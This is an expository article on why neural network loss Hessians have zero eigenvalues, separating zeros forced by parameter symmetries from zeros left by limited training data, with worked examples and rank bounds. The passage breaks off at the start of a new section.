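# Separating symmetry-induced and data-induced zero eigenvalues of the loss Hessian

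## The Hessian, its zero eigenvalues and a three-parameter example

The Hessian of a neural network's loss is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the network's parameters. It describes how the loss curves around the current parameter setting. In trained networks, most of its eigenvalues are zero or very small, so the loss is nearly flat in most directions of parameter space. The zero eigenvalues have different sources. If the architecture has a symmetry, the parameters can change without changing the function the network computes. The training data can also leave part of the function undetermined, and some units can be redundant in ways that no symmetry explains.

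The source of a zero eigenvalue matters because people draw conclusions from the zeros. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann, in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, interpret the number of nonzero eigenvalues (the rank) as the effective number of parameters. Other authors take flatness as a sign that a network will do well on new data. But two very different kinds of direction can produce a zero: those that change no prediction on any input, and those that change predictions only on inputs outside the training set.

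### Loss, gradient, Hessian

Let θ stand for the list of a network's M parameters and f(θ, x) for its output on an input x. A function ℓ(f, y) measures how far the output lies from the target y, and the training loss L(θ) is the average of ℓ over the training examples. The gradient ∇L collects the M first derivatives of L. The Hessian H is the M × M matrix whose entry in row i and column j is ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ. For a small step δ,

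L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

and the tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) introduces the Hessian in just this way, as the source of the curvature in the quadratic expansion.

An eigenvector of H is a nonzero vector v for which Hv = λv. If v has length one, the eigenvalue λ is the second derivative of the loss along v. A critical point is a parameter setting at which the gradient is zero. The linear term in the loss's Taylor expansion vanishes there, so the point is a local minimum if all eigenvalues are positive and a saddle if some are positive and some negative. If none is negative and some are zero, the second-order test is inconclusive. For example, t³, t⁴ and the constant 0 all have second derivative zero at t = 0, but only t⁴ has a strict minimum there.

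A null direction is a direction v with Hv = 0. The null directions together form the null space, or kernel, whose dimension is the number of zero eigenvalues. Hv = 0 is a stronger condition than zero curvature along v. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) gives the example of ξ² − ζ² at the origin. The function is constant along the line ξ = ζ, but its Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and −2 and so has no null direction. At a local minimum the two conditions are equivalent, because H has no negative eigenvalues to cancel the positive ones. Arjevani also notes that the kernel does not depend on how one measures lengths in parameter space, while the rest of the spectrum does. For example, changing the units of one weight alters the positive eigenvalues but not the number of zeros.

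### The Gauss–Newton matrix and the residual term

The loss depends on the parameters only through the network's output. For a network with one output, differentiating ℓ(f) twice by the chain rule gives

∇²ℓ = ℓ″(f) ∇f ∇fᵀ + ℓ′(f) ∇²f,

where ℓ′ and ℓ″ are derivatives with respect to the output and ∇ acts on the parameters. Averaging over the training examples splits the Hessian into H = G + R. The Gauss–Newton matrix G contains only first derivatives of the output. The residual term R contains the second derivatives, each weighted by ℓ′. For the squared loss ½(f − y)², ℓ″ is 1 and ℓ′ is simply the error f − y. Singh and colleagues call the two parts the outer-product Hessian and the functional Hessian.

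The Jacobian J is the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs, with one row for each training input (and for each output, if there are several). Under squared loss with N training examples, G = JᵀJ/N. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) explains that G is the Hessian the loss would have if one replaced the network with its linear approximation at the current parameters. Since vᵀGv is the average of (∇f(xᵢ)·v)² over the training inputs, G has no negative eigenvalues, and Gv = 0 exactly when a step along v changes no training output to first order. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) credits Schraudolph with extending the construction in 2002 from least squares to other losses. G still has no negative eigenvalues as long as the loss is convex in the output.

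This makes G much easier to reason about than H. The simplest case in which the two agree is an exact fit. If f(xᵢ) = yᵢ on every training example, squared loss has ℓ′ = 0 on each of them, so every term of R is zero. With softmax cross-entropy and ordinary class labels, a network only approaches this limit, because the predicted probability of the right class never reaches one.

Noisy labels rule out an exact fit, but R can still vanish if L is the expected loss, the average over the distribution that generates the data. Arjevani calls a model well-specified at a parameter setting if, for almost every input x, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output averages to zero over the labels that can occur with that x. Under squared loss, this means that f(x) is the mean of y given x. Individual errors may be large, but ∇²f does not depend on the label, so the errors cancel when averaged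 over the labels at each x, and R is zero. On a finite sample they cancel only approximately, and noise of standard deviation σ typically leaves a remainder of order σ/√N at such a setting. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) makes the same point for likelihood-based losses, where G is the Fisher information matrix and approaches the Hessian as the model's density approaches the true distribution.

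A zero gradient does not guarantee that R vanishes. In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) argued that one can ignore R near a minimum if ℓ′ and ∇²f are uncorrelated across examples. The argument also needs ℓ′ to average to zero, which it does at any critical point if the network has an output bias, since the derivative of L with respect to that bias is the average of ℓ′. Whether the correlation is absent is an empirical question, and their evidence was indirect. Negative eigenvalues can come only from R, and those they found after training were orders of magnitude smaller than the large positive ones. Arjevani objects that R can be substantial at local minima that are not global.

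### The first observations of the spectrum

In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) computed complete Hessians for small networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They trained some on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and others on two clusters of points in the plane. In both cases, they found many eigenvalues at or near zero and a few large ones. For the two clusters there were two large eigenvalues, and enlarging the network from 18 parameters to 434 added only to the group near zero. The following year Sagun and colleagues varied the number of clusters from 2 to 50 and reported that the number of large eigenvalues matched the number of classes exactly, but their own table shows exceptions. For ReLU networks under full-batch gradient descent, a hand-chosen threshold gives 2, 5, 10, 21 and 49 large eigenvalues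 for 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 classes. For networks with tanh units, the widest gap in the spectrum comes after two or three eigenvalues regardless of the number of classes. These networks had only thousands of parameters, and *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) called it highly unclear whether the pattern would hold in networks with many millions, though later work has reported similar spectra across a wide range of architectures. Training also never reached an exact critical point. In the two-cluster experiments it stopped with a gradient norm of about 10⁻⁴, and some small negative eigenvalues remained. The group near zero is therefore not the same as the null space.

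### A model with three parameters

An example small enough to work out by hand already has zeros from two sources. Let the input be a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) and let

f(x) = a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂).

This is a network with one linear hidden unit, incoming weights w₁ and w₂, and outgoing weight a. The target is y = x₁, the inputs satisfy E[x₁²] = 1, and every training input has x₂ = 0. The loss is then

L = ½E(f − y)² = ½(aw₁ − 1)².

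The weight w₂ has dropped out. The gradient is (w₁(aw₁ − 1), a(aw₁ − 1), 0), with the parameters in the order a, w₁, w₂, and one more round of differentiation gives the Hessian at any parameter setting:

| | a | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | w₁² | 2aw₁ − 1 | 0 |
| **w₁** | 2aw₁ − 1 | a² | 0 |
| **w₂** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Jacobian's row for a training input is x₁·(w₁, a, 0). The Gauss–Newton matrix therefore has the same diagonal as the Hessian and aw₁ in the two off-diagonal entries. The residual term adds the remaining aw₁ − 1 to those entries and is zero elsewhere.

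The gradient vanishes in two situations. One is a = w₁ = 0, where the network outputs zero on every training input and the loss is ½. Here G is zero, so the Hessian equals R and has eigenvalues 1, −1 and 0. The error on each example is −x₁ and the mixed second derivative of the output with respect to a and w₁ is x₁, so the two are perfectly negatively correlated and the condition for ignoring R fails. Using G alone would give three zero eigenvalues at this saddle, but the Hessian has only one.

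The gradient also vanishes wherever aw₁ = 1, whatever the value of w₂. The network then fits the training data exactly and R is zero. What is left is the outer product of the vector (w₁, a, 0) with itself. Its eigenvalues are

a² + w₁², 0 and 0,

with (w₁, a, 0) as the eigenvector for a² + w₁². At a = w₁ = 1 they are 2, 0 and 0. The null space is the plane perpendicular to (w₁, a, 0).

One of the two zeros comes from rescaling. If we divide a by any s > 0 and multiply w₁ and w₂ by s, the factors cancel in f(x) for every input, including inputs that never occur in training, so the loss stays the same for any data set. The rescaled parameters form a curve, the orbit of the symmetry. At s = 1 the velocity along this curve is (−a, w₁, w₂), which is perpendicular to (w₁, a, 0) and therefore lies in the null space.

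The other zero eigenvalue arises because x₂ is zero on every training input. A step along w₂ alone, the direction (0, 0, 1), changes the output by a·x₂ per unit, so it has no effect on the training outputs but can change the output on other inputs. For example, raising w₂ from 0 to 5 with a = w₁ = 1 keeps the training loss at exactly zero, but changes the output on the input (1, 1) from 1, which is correct, to 6.

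Counting also gives two zero eigenvalues. The model has three parameters, but the function it computes depends only on the two products aw₁ and aw₂, which accounts for one zero. The training data fix only one of these products, aw₁, which accounts for the other.

This reasoning used the formula for f and the fact that x₂ is zero in the training set, not just the Hessian. Suppose that someone has only the matrix, at a = w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Its upper-left 2 × 2 block is all ones and every other entry is zero. A numerical routine will return two perpendicular unit vectors that span the null plane, but any such pair is equally valid. It may well return ½(−1, 1, √2) and ½(1, −1, √2). Both change the output when x₂ is nonzero, and neither is the rescaling direction, although that direction lies in the plane they span.

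Choosing a different basis would not solve the problem, because a different model can have the same Hessian. Linear regression, g(z) = p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + p₃z₃, again with squared loss, has Hessian E[zzᵀ]. If z₁ always equals z₂, z₃ is always zero and E[z₁²] = 1 on the training inputs, this is the same matrix as before. But different settings of p₁, p₂ and p₃ always give different functions, so the model has no symmetry that could produce a zero eigenvalue. Both zero eigenvalues come from the data, and inputs that varied independently in all three coordinates would remove them.

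To separate the two zeros, one has to look beyond the matrix and ask what would happen to each if the data or the architecture changed, or if the parameters moved to another point on the same orbit.

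## Zero eigenvalues forced by parameter symmetries

The architecture alone is enough to predict some of the zero eigenvalues, including the rescaling zero of the three-parameter model. In general, the symmetries force at least d zero eigenvalues at a critical point, where d is the dimension of the orbit through that point.

### Orbits and generators

A continuous symmetry is a smooth family of invertible maps φ(α, ·) of parameter space, indexed by a number α, with φ(0, θ) = θ and

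L(φ(α, θ)) = L(θ) for every α and every θ.

The orbit of θ is the set of points φ(α, θ). The generator φ′(θ) is the velocity ∂φ/∂α at α = 0, so it is tangent to the orbit. For rescaling in the three-parameter model, with s = e^α, the generator is (−a, w₁, w₂), which varies from point to point. If a network has several continuous symmetries, the orbit can have more than one dimension, and the generators span its tangent space.

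This definition is too broad if taken literally. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, count every invertible map that preserves the loss as a symmetry, and note that the full set is often hard to characterise. With enough freedom in choosing the map, almost any direction that leaves the function unchanged could generate a symmetry. The term "orbit direction" is therefore useful only if it means a null direction tangent to the orbit of an explicit symmetry, one whose formula follows from the architecture or the loss and holds for any data.

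### Differentiating the invariance twice

Differentiating L(φ(α, θ)) = L(θ) with respect to α at α = 0 gives

∇L·φ′ = 0.

The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the generator at every θ. Since this equation holds at every θ, it can be differentiated again, this time with respect to θ. The product rule gives one term in which the derivative acts on ∇L and one in which it acts on φ′:

Hφ′ + [∂φ′]ᵀ∇L = 0.

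Here ∂φ′ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is ∂φ′ᵢ/∂θⱼ. At a critical point the gradient is zero, so the second term vanishes and Hφ′ = 0. If the generator φ′ is nonzero, it is a null direction of H.

In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) derived both equations and applied them to softmax outputs, batch normalisation and ReLU units. In *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics*, Yang and Ziyin (2025) credit them with the second-order identity and recover it from a broader identity that also covers parameter transformations that change the output in a known way. They conclude that if q generators are linearly independent at a critical point, the Hessian there has at least q zero eigenvalues.

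Their broader setting includes transformations that are not symmetries, and these need not produce zero eigenvalues. For example, multiplying all three parameters of the model by λ multiplies the output by λ². This moves the parameters in the direction (a, w₁, w₂), and at an exact fit the second derivative of the loss along that vector is 4.

The identity Hφ′ = 0 also has a geometric explanation. A smooth map with a smooth inverse that preserves the loss takes critical points to critical points, so the gradient is zero along the whole orbit of a critical point. Hφ′ is the rate at which the gradient changes along that orbit, so it is zero.

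Arjevani's Proposition 17 shows that at any critical point, the Hessian's kernel contains all directions tangent to a symmetry orbit. At a local minimum or maximum, it also contains all directions tangent to the set of points with equal loss, including those that no symmetry explains. At a saddle point, a curve of constant loss does not guarantee a zero eigenvalue, because the gradient can be nonzero elsewhere on the curve, as it is for ξ² − ζ² along the line ξ = ζ.

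The derivation does not require bounded orbits, so it also covers rescaling, whose orbits go to infinity as s grows. By contrast, *A General Topological Symmetry Index for Critical Orbits* (Liu, 2026) gives a topological test for the existence of critical orbits that applies only to compact groups, such as rotations, and so excludes ReLU rescaling.

### What happens away from critical points

The function L(x, y) = (x² + y² − 1)² has a circular valley of minima at radius 1. Rotations about the origin leave it unchanged, and their generator is (−y, x). At a point (x, 0) the gradient is (4x(x² − 1), 0) and the Hessian is diagonal, with entries

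12x² − 4 and 4(x² − 1).

At the minimum (1, 0), the eigenvalues are 8 and 0, and the generator (0, 1) is an eigenvector for the zero eigenvalue. At (2, 0), they are 44 and 12. The generator there, (0, 2), is tangent to a circle of constant loss, but the curvature along it is positive.

*Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) accounts for this by splitting a straight step into a rotation and a small outward shift. A step of length ε from (2, 0) in the y direction leaves the circle of radius 2 and ends at a radius of about 2 + ε²/4. The loss rises outwards at a rate of 24, so the step raises it by about 6ε², which is ½·12·ε². In the identity, Hφ′ = (0, 24) and [∂φ′]ᵀ∇L = (0, −24). Inside the valley, the slope has the opposite sign, and so does the curvature, which is −3 at (½, 0).

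The identity also limits how far the eigenvalue can be from zero when the gradient is small but nonzero. For rescaling, ∂φ′ is diagonal with entries 1, −1 and 0, so the norm of Hφ′ is at most the gradient norm. A symmetric matrix H with |Hv| ≤ ε|v| for some nonzero v must have an eigenvalue between −ε and ε. Training in the two-cluster experiments stopped at a gradient norm of about 10⁻⁴. At a norm of 10⁻⁴, if a ReLU unit's generator has length 1, the Hessian must have an eigenvalue within 10⁻⁴ of zero, though it need not be exactly zero.

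### Why the Gauss–Newton matrix keeps these zeros

Most symmetries of an architecture preserve the output on every input, not just the loss. Differentiating f(φ(α, θ), x) = f(θ, x) at α = 0 gives ∇f(θ, x)·φ′ = 0 for every input and every parameter setting. The Gauss–Newton matrix G therefore satisfies Gφ′ = 0 at every point, critical or not, so any nonzero Hφ′ must come from the residual term R.

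The three-parameter model shows this at a = 2, w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0, where the output on the training inputs is twice the target. The gradient is (1, 2, 0) and the rescaling generator is (−2, 1, 0). The three matrices act on the generator as follows:

| Matrix | Upper-left 2 × 2 block | Result of applying it to (−2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| G | rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) | (0, 0, 0) |
| R | rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (1, −2, 0) |
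| H = G + R | rows (1, 3) and (3, 4) | (1, −2, 0) |

The Hessian's block has determinant −5, so neither of its eigenvalues is zero. The Hessian's only remaining zero eigenvalue is along w₂ and comes from the data, while G still has both zero eigenvalues.

Kühn and Rosenow explain this another way. For squared loss and softmax cross-entropy, G is the Hessian of a different loss, whose targets are the network's current outputs. The network fits those targets perfectly, so the current parameters are always a critical point of that loss, and Hφ′ = 0 applies.

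### Counting the zeros for each architecture

For generic weights, meaning all weights outside a special set such as those with whole rows of zeros, the common symmetries force the following numbers of zeros:

| Component | Transformation | Zeros at a critical point | Exact zeros of H elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU unit | incoming weights and bias × s, outgoing weights ÷ s | 1 | not in general |
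| Linear hidden layer with h units | W₁ → MW₁, W₂ → W₂M⁻¹ | h² | not in general |
| Batch-normalised unit | incoming weights × s | 1 | not in general |
| Attention head | invertible matrices inside the query–key and value–output products | d_k² + d_v² | not in general |
| Softmax after a last hidden layer with h units | same vector added to each class's weights, same number to each class's bias | h + 1 | yes |
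| Any layer of interchangeable units | permutation | 0 | no |

The rescaling symmetry holds for ReLU because ReLU(sz) = s·ReLU(z) for every positive s. It also holds for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. Each unit's generator contains its incoming weights and bias with a plus sign and its outgoing weights with a minus sign. In a network with two hidden layers of h units each, a weight between the layers is outgoing for one unit and incoming for another, so it appears in two generators. The generators are still linearly independent for generic weights. Accordingly, Arjevani's Corollary 18 gives 2h zero eigenvalues for such a network, in G at every parameter setting and in H at critical points.

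Linear layers have many more symmetries, since replacing W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹ leaves the product W₂W₁ unchanged for any invertible matrix M. If the input and hidden layers both have N units and there are C ≤ N outputs, Kühn and Rosenow find exactly N² zero eigenvalues, and the other NC are generically nonzero. If the hidden layer has h units, with C < h < N, there are h² + (N − h)(h − C) zeros. The first h² come from the invertible matrices, and the rest come from changes to W₁ that W₂ maps to zero, which are an early example of flat directions outside the symmetry orbits. A ReLU between the layers preserves only the symmetries given by positive diagonal matrices, so the number of independent symmetry directions falls from h² to h. Kühn and Rosenow argue that the lost symmetries are only weakly broken and still produce small eigenvalues.

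Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of a unit's input over a batch and divides by the standard deviation. Multiplying the incoming weights w by a positive number therefore leaves the loss unchanged, and the generator of this symmetry is w itself. The identity of Kunin and colleagues becomes Hw = −g, where g is the gradient with respect to w. Because g·w = 0, the curvature wᵀHw is zero at every point, as expected when the orbit is a straight ray. But w is a null direction only where g = 0. Where g is not zero, the Hessian must have a negative eigenvalue, because if it had none, zero curvature along w would imply Hw = 0.

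Batch normalisation subtracts the mean, which cancels any bias added before it, so each such bias adds another zero eigenvalue at every parameter setting. Layer normalisation takes the mean and standard deviation over the units of a layer instead of over the batch. All the incoming weights and biases of the layer then share a single scale, which gives one zero eigenvalue from scaling for the whole layer. Implementations usually add a small constant to the variance, which makes these scale symmetries approximate.

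An attention head uses a query matrix and a key matrix, each with d_k columns, to compute how strongly each token in a sequence draws on the others. The scores depend only on the product of the query matrix and the transposed key matrix, so multiplying the first on the right by an invertible d_k × d_k matrix and the second on the left by its inverse leaves them unchanged. Zhao and colleagues show that the same symmetry exists between the value matrix, which has d_v columns, and the head's block of the output matrix. With d_k = d_v = 64, a head has d_k² + d_v² = 8,192 symmetry directions, which is about 4 per cent of its 196,608 weights if the token vectors have 768 entries. Rotary position embeddings reduce this count because they rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on the token's position, and only matrices that commute with these rotations still leave the scores unchanged. If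 all rotation frequencies differ, the query–key symmetry accounts for d_k zero eigenvalues instead of d_k².

In a convolutional network, a small architectural detail can change the number of symmetry directions. For a one-dimensional convolution with K kernel weights, followed by a linear readout, Kühn and Rosenow find K symmetry directions if the input wraps around at its ends. Without the wrap-around, the only exact symmetry direction left rescales the kernel against the readout.

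Logit shifts are the only case in the table where the zeros of H do not depend on the gradient. Adding the same number to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. In the last layer, this means adding the same vector of length h to every class's weights and the same number to every class's bias. The generator φ′ does not depend on θ, so ∂φ′ = 0 and the identity reduces to Hφ′ = 0 everywhere.

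For any network whose final layer is fully connected with two outputs, Arjevani's Theorem 20 gives at least h + 1 zero eigenvalues under cross-entropy wherever the Hessian exists, or h if the final layer has no bias. The argument from the constant generator, which is Kunin and colleagues' identity for translations, works for any number of classes. For two classes and two hidden layers of h ReLU units, Corollary 18 adds these h + 1 zeros to the 2h from rescaling, for a total of 3h + 1.

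These exact symmetries account for only a small part of the near-zero eigenvalues in an ordinary ReLU network. Kühn and Rosenow trained one on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network has two hidden layers of 128 units, no biases and 410,880 parameters. Rescaling gives 256 symmetry directions and the logit shift gives 128, together less than 0.1 per cent of the dimensions of the parameter space. These counts refer to the data loss, because weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, breaks the rescaling symmetries.

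### Why permutations give no zeros

Swapping two hidden units, along with all their weights, leaves the function unchanged. But the swap is discrete, so there is no parameter α to differentiate and hence no generator. The h! permutations of a layer's units produce separate copies of a minimum, and the loss can curve upwards in every direction around each copy. For example, (x² − 1)² stays the same when x changes sign. It has minima at 1 and −1, and its second derivative is 8 at both.

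Discrete symmetries do constrain the Hessian at points that they leave fixed. If P is the matrix of the swap and Pθ = θ, Yang and Ziyin show that PᵀHP = H. Suppose that each of two identical units has a single parameter and there are no others. Then H has the form

| | unit 1 | unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **unit 1** | p | q |
| **unit 2** | q | p |

with eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) and eigenvalues p + q and p − q. The symmetry determines the eigenvectors, but it does not make either eigenvalue zero. Identical units can cause zeros for another reason, namely that they are redundant.

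The number of zero eigenvalues forced by symmetry therefore depends heavily on the activation function. A tanh network computes the same function if units within a layer are permuted, or if all of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights change sign. Zhao and colleagues cite theorems showing that, under stated conditions, two tanh networks compute the same function only if they are related by these changes. Under those conditions, a tanh network with squared loss has no continuous symmetry that would force a zero eigenvalue.

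### Where the orbit loses dimensions

A group of symmetries does not always contribute its full number of zeros. Let Γ be the group and Γ_p the subgroup of transformations that leave the point p where it is. The dimension of each is the number of independent continuous parameters needed to describe it. Then

dimension of the orbit of p = dim Γ − dim Γ_p,

and by Arjevani's Proposition 17 this is the number of null directions that the symmetries supply at a critical point.

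For a single unit, the rescaling group has dimension 1. If all of the unit's weights and its bias are zero, rescaling leaves the point fixed, so dim Γ_p is also 1 and the orbit has dimension 0. The generator is then the zero vector, so Hφ′ = 0 holds for any H. The simplest example is the three-parameter model without w₂, whose loss is ½(aw₁ − 1)². Every minimum has one zero eigenvalue, but the saddle at a = w₁ = 0 has eigenvalues 1 and −1. Similarly, the centre of the circular valley is a critical point that every rotation leaves fixed, and both eigenvalues there are −4.

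With w₂ restored, the Hessian at a = w₁ = 0 has one zero eigenvalue, along w₂, for every value of w₂. If w₂ = 1, the orbit is the half-line of positive w₂, so the corresponding eigenvector is tangent to the orbit. If w₂ = 0, the Hessian is the same but the orbit is a single point, so rescaling no longer explains the zero eigenvalue.

A unit with some zero weights keeps the zero eigenvalue from its rescaling symmetry as long as its nonzero weights connect it to the rest of the network. In a deeper network, a group of hidden units can lose one zero eigenvalue even though every unit in it has a nonzero weight. This happens if nonzero weights connect the units to each other but none connects the group to the inputs, a bias or the outputs. Multiplying the incoming weights of every unit in the group by s and dividing the outgoing weights by s then leaves the weights within the group unchanged.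 The number of rescaling directions is therefore the number of hidden units minus the number of such detached groups. A single unit whose weights and bias are all zero also counts as a detached group.

For a linear hidden layer with h units, the loss of dimensions depends on the ranks r₁ and r₂ of the two weight matrices. An infinitesimal transformation A leaves both matrices fixed if AW₁ = 0 and W₂A = 0. Such matrices form a space of dimension (h − r₁)(h − r₂), so the orbit has dimension

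h² − (h − r₁)(h − r₂).

If either matrix has rank h, the Hessian has all h² zeros. With h = 10 and r₁ = r₂ = 3, the invertible matrices account for 51 zeros instead of 100. The Hessian may still have more zeros, because low rank and disconnected units often create other null directions.

### Symmetries of the function, the loss and the data

Unlike a symmetry of the function, a symmetry of the loss can change the network's outputs without changing the loss. Zhao and colleagues give an example from self-supervised learning, where a linear network f(x) = Wx trains on pairs of inputs and the loss depends only on the products f(x)·f(x′). Rotating all the output vectors together preserves these products, so the corresponding change to W leaves the loss the same for any data, although it changes the output for almost every input.

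Both types produce Hessian zeros at critical points, since the identity requires only that L be invariant, but they can affect the Gauss–Newton matrix G differently. In the circular valley, suppose the network's single output is x² + y² and the loss is the squared distance of this output from 1. Rotations leave the output unchanged, so G annihilates their generator everywhere. If the network instead has two outputs, x and y, and the same loss (x² + y² − 1)², rotations change the outputs but not the loss. Because the outputs are linear in the parameters, R is zero and G equals the whole Hessian. At (2, 0), G's eigenvalue along the generator is 12.

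The logit shift's type depends on whether we treat the class scores or the probabilities as the output, because the shift changes only the scores. G maps its generator to zero in either case, because the second derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the scores is zero along an equal shift of all scores.

Some invariances of L hold only because of the data. If the input distribution is rotationally invariant and the target depends only on the length of x, rotating all the first-layer weight vectors together leaves the expected loss unchanged. This also gives null directions at critical points, but another input distribution would remove them. Arjevani separates these invariances from what the paper calls internal symmetries, which act on the parameters alone, preserve the loss on every possible example, and therefore guarantee a zero eigenvalue whatever the data.

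The three-parameter model has an invariance of each type. The rescaling invariance is internal. Adding a constant to w₂ also leaves L unchanged at every parameter setting, but only because every training example has x₂ = 0. The generator of this shift, (0, 0, 1), is constant, so by the identity it lies in the kernel of H everywhere, as with a logit shift.

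## Zero eigenvalues left by limited data

In the three-parameter model, w₂ is free because every training input has x₂ = 0. Having too few examples can also leave a direction free. Both cases produce a data-null direction, along which the output changes on some inputs but, to first order, on none of the training inputs. More examples from the same distribution can remove zeros caused by too few examples, but zeros caused by a lack of variation in the inputs, like the one for w₂, remain until the inputs vary in new directions.

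### Too few examples

Let n be the number of training examples, C the number of outputs and p the number of parameters. For example i, let Jᵢ be the C × p matrix of first derivatives of the outputs, and let Bᵢ be the C × C matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The Gauss–Newton matrix is then

G = (1/n) Σᵢ JᵢᵀBᵢJᵢ.

If Jᵢv = 0 for every i, then Gv = 0. The conditions Jᵢv = 0 are nC linear equations in p unknowns, so their solutions form a space of dimension at least p − nC. G therefore has rank at most nC and at least p − nC zero eigenvalues, at every parameter setting and for any architecture.

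With softmax cross-entropy, the upper bound on the rank drops to n(C − 1). Bᵢ maps an equal shift of all class scores to zero, so v is in the null space if Jᵢv is such a shift for every example i. This condition imposes C − 1 equations per example instead of C.

If the network fits the data exactly under squared loss, H = G, so the Hessian also has at least p − nC zero eigenvalues. Otherwise, the residual term R can raise the Hessian's rank above nC. For example, if the three-parameter model's only training input is (1, 0), then nC = 1, but the Hessian has rank 2 at the saddle a = w₁ = 0.

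Once nC ≥ p, the bound no longer forces any eigenvalue to be zero. Each example supplies several equations, so this can happen even when a network has more parameters than training examples. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) argues that most modern networks should have true zero eigenvalues because they have more parameters than training examples, but that comparison doesn't account for the number of equations per example. For a classifier with ten classes and 270,000 parameters, approximately the size of the network in that paper, 30,000 examples are enough that the bound no longer guarantees any zero eigenvalues. For a language model with a billion parameters and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about 20,000 token predictions are enough.

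The CIFAR-10 network of Kühn and Rosenow has 410,880 parameters. The 50,000 training images give up to 450,000 equations, so the rank bound is uninformative if the loss includes every image. G still has 384 exactly zero eigenvalues from rescaling and logit shifts, and many others remain close to zero. Singh and colleagues criticise rank bounds of this type because they often exceed the number of parameters.

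When the bound p − nC is positive, it counts zero eigenvalues from every source. With the single training input (1, 0), the three-parameter model has p − nC = 2, and one of these two zeros comes from the rescaling symmetry, so adding data cannot remove it.

### Cooper's theorem

The rank bound applies to one parameter setting at a time. In *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Cooper (2018) proved a corresponding result about the set of all parameter settings that fit the data exactly. The network has one output and a smooth activation function, and is trained with a squared loss on n distinct inputs, with p > n. The parameter settings with zero loss, if any exist, then form a smooth surface of dimension p − n, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the labels.

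The proof combines the n errors f(xᵢ) − yᵢ into one map from the p parameters to n numbers. The exact fits are the points this map sends to zero. If the gradients of the n errors are linearly independent at every exact fit, each error removes one dimension, so the set of exact fits has dimension p − n. If they are not, an arbitrarily small shift of the labels can make them independent at every exact fit. This follows from Sard's theorem, which states that the values a smooth map takes at points where its derivative has less than full rank have total volume zero.

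Cooper showed that, under the same independence condition, the Hessian at an exact fit has n positive eigenvalues and p − n zero eigenvalues. Every null direction is then tangent to the surface of exact fits. With C outputs, the counts become nC and p − nC.

The existence of zero-loss solutions needs a separate proof. Cooper proved it for feedforward networks whose last hidden layer has at least n units and whose activation function is smooth, zero for negative inputs and increasing for positive ones. The theorem does not directly cover standard ReLU, which is not smooth at zero. It also does not cover softmax cross-entropy with ordinary class labels, because that loss never reaches zero.

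Changing the labels, as the theorem may require, can eliminate every exact fit. Suppose the three-parameter model has two training inputs, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with labels 1 and −1. The exact fits satisfy aw₁ = 1 and form a surface of dimension 2, although p − n is 1. The gradients of the two errors are multiples of each other, so the independence condition fails. If we change the second label to −1.001, no exact fit exists, because the model's outputs on these two inputs always sum to zero. The theorem holds for the altered labels only because it allows the set of exact fits to be empty.

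Like the rank bound, the theorem does not distinguish zeros caused by symmetry from zeros caused by limited data. A symmetry of the function takes one exact fit to another, so the orbit of an exact fit lies inside the surface, and the surface's p − n dimensions include the directions along that orbit.

### Inputs that do not vary

Suppose the training inputs have d coordinates but span only an r-dimensional space, and the first hidden layer has h₁ units. If u is perpendicular to every training input, we can add any multiple of u to a unit's incoming weights without changing its pre-activations on the training set. Each unit has d − r independent choices of u, which gives h₁(d − r) null directions for any activation function and any number of examples. For instance, if a corner pixel is black in every training image of handwritten digits, the weights from that pixel to the first-layer units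 don't affect the training loss.

If a feature has a constant nonzero value and the units have biases, a change in the feature's weight can cancel against a change in the bias, so each unit still has one free direction. Without biases, the constant feature acts as a bias, and its weights affect the training outputs. The relevant r is therefore the rank of E[xxᵀ], computed without subtracting the mean. For units with biases, one first appends a constant 1 to every input.

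Null directions of this kind do not depend on the errors. A step of any length along them leaves every training output unchanged, so the loss does not depend on that coordinate and Hv = 0 even away from critical points. By contrast, a direction that is free only because examples are scarce may leave the outputs unchanged to first order but change them to second order. R can then give it curvature when the fit is not exact.

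For ReLU networks without biases, Singh and colleagues give a formula that includes both the narrow-input zeros and the rescaling zeros. The rank of G is at most

p − h₁(d − r) − (number of hidden units).

They proved this for one hidden layer, under mild conditions on the weights and data. The proof also covers linear units. In their experiments, the result also held for deeper networks, as long as every unit was active on some inputs. For the three-parameter model, the formula gives the correct rank of 3 − 1·(2 − 1) − 1 = 1.

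In linear networks, the number of examples matters only through r. If no hidden layer is too narrow, G has rank exactly Cr. For n < d examples in general position, r = n, so the rank is Cn, the largest value the sample-count bound allows. Once n reaches d, the rank stays at Cd. Singh and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10 images reduced to 64 input dimensions, where their formula matched the measured Hessian rank at every sample size.

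Later layers can also produce zero eigenvalues, if the hidden activations they receive on the training set span fewer dimensions than there are units. These zeros come from the data only if other inputs would produce activations outside that span.

### Letting x₂ vary

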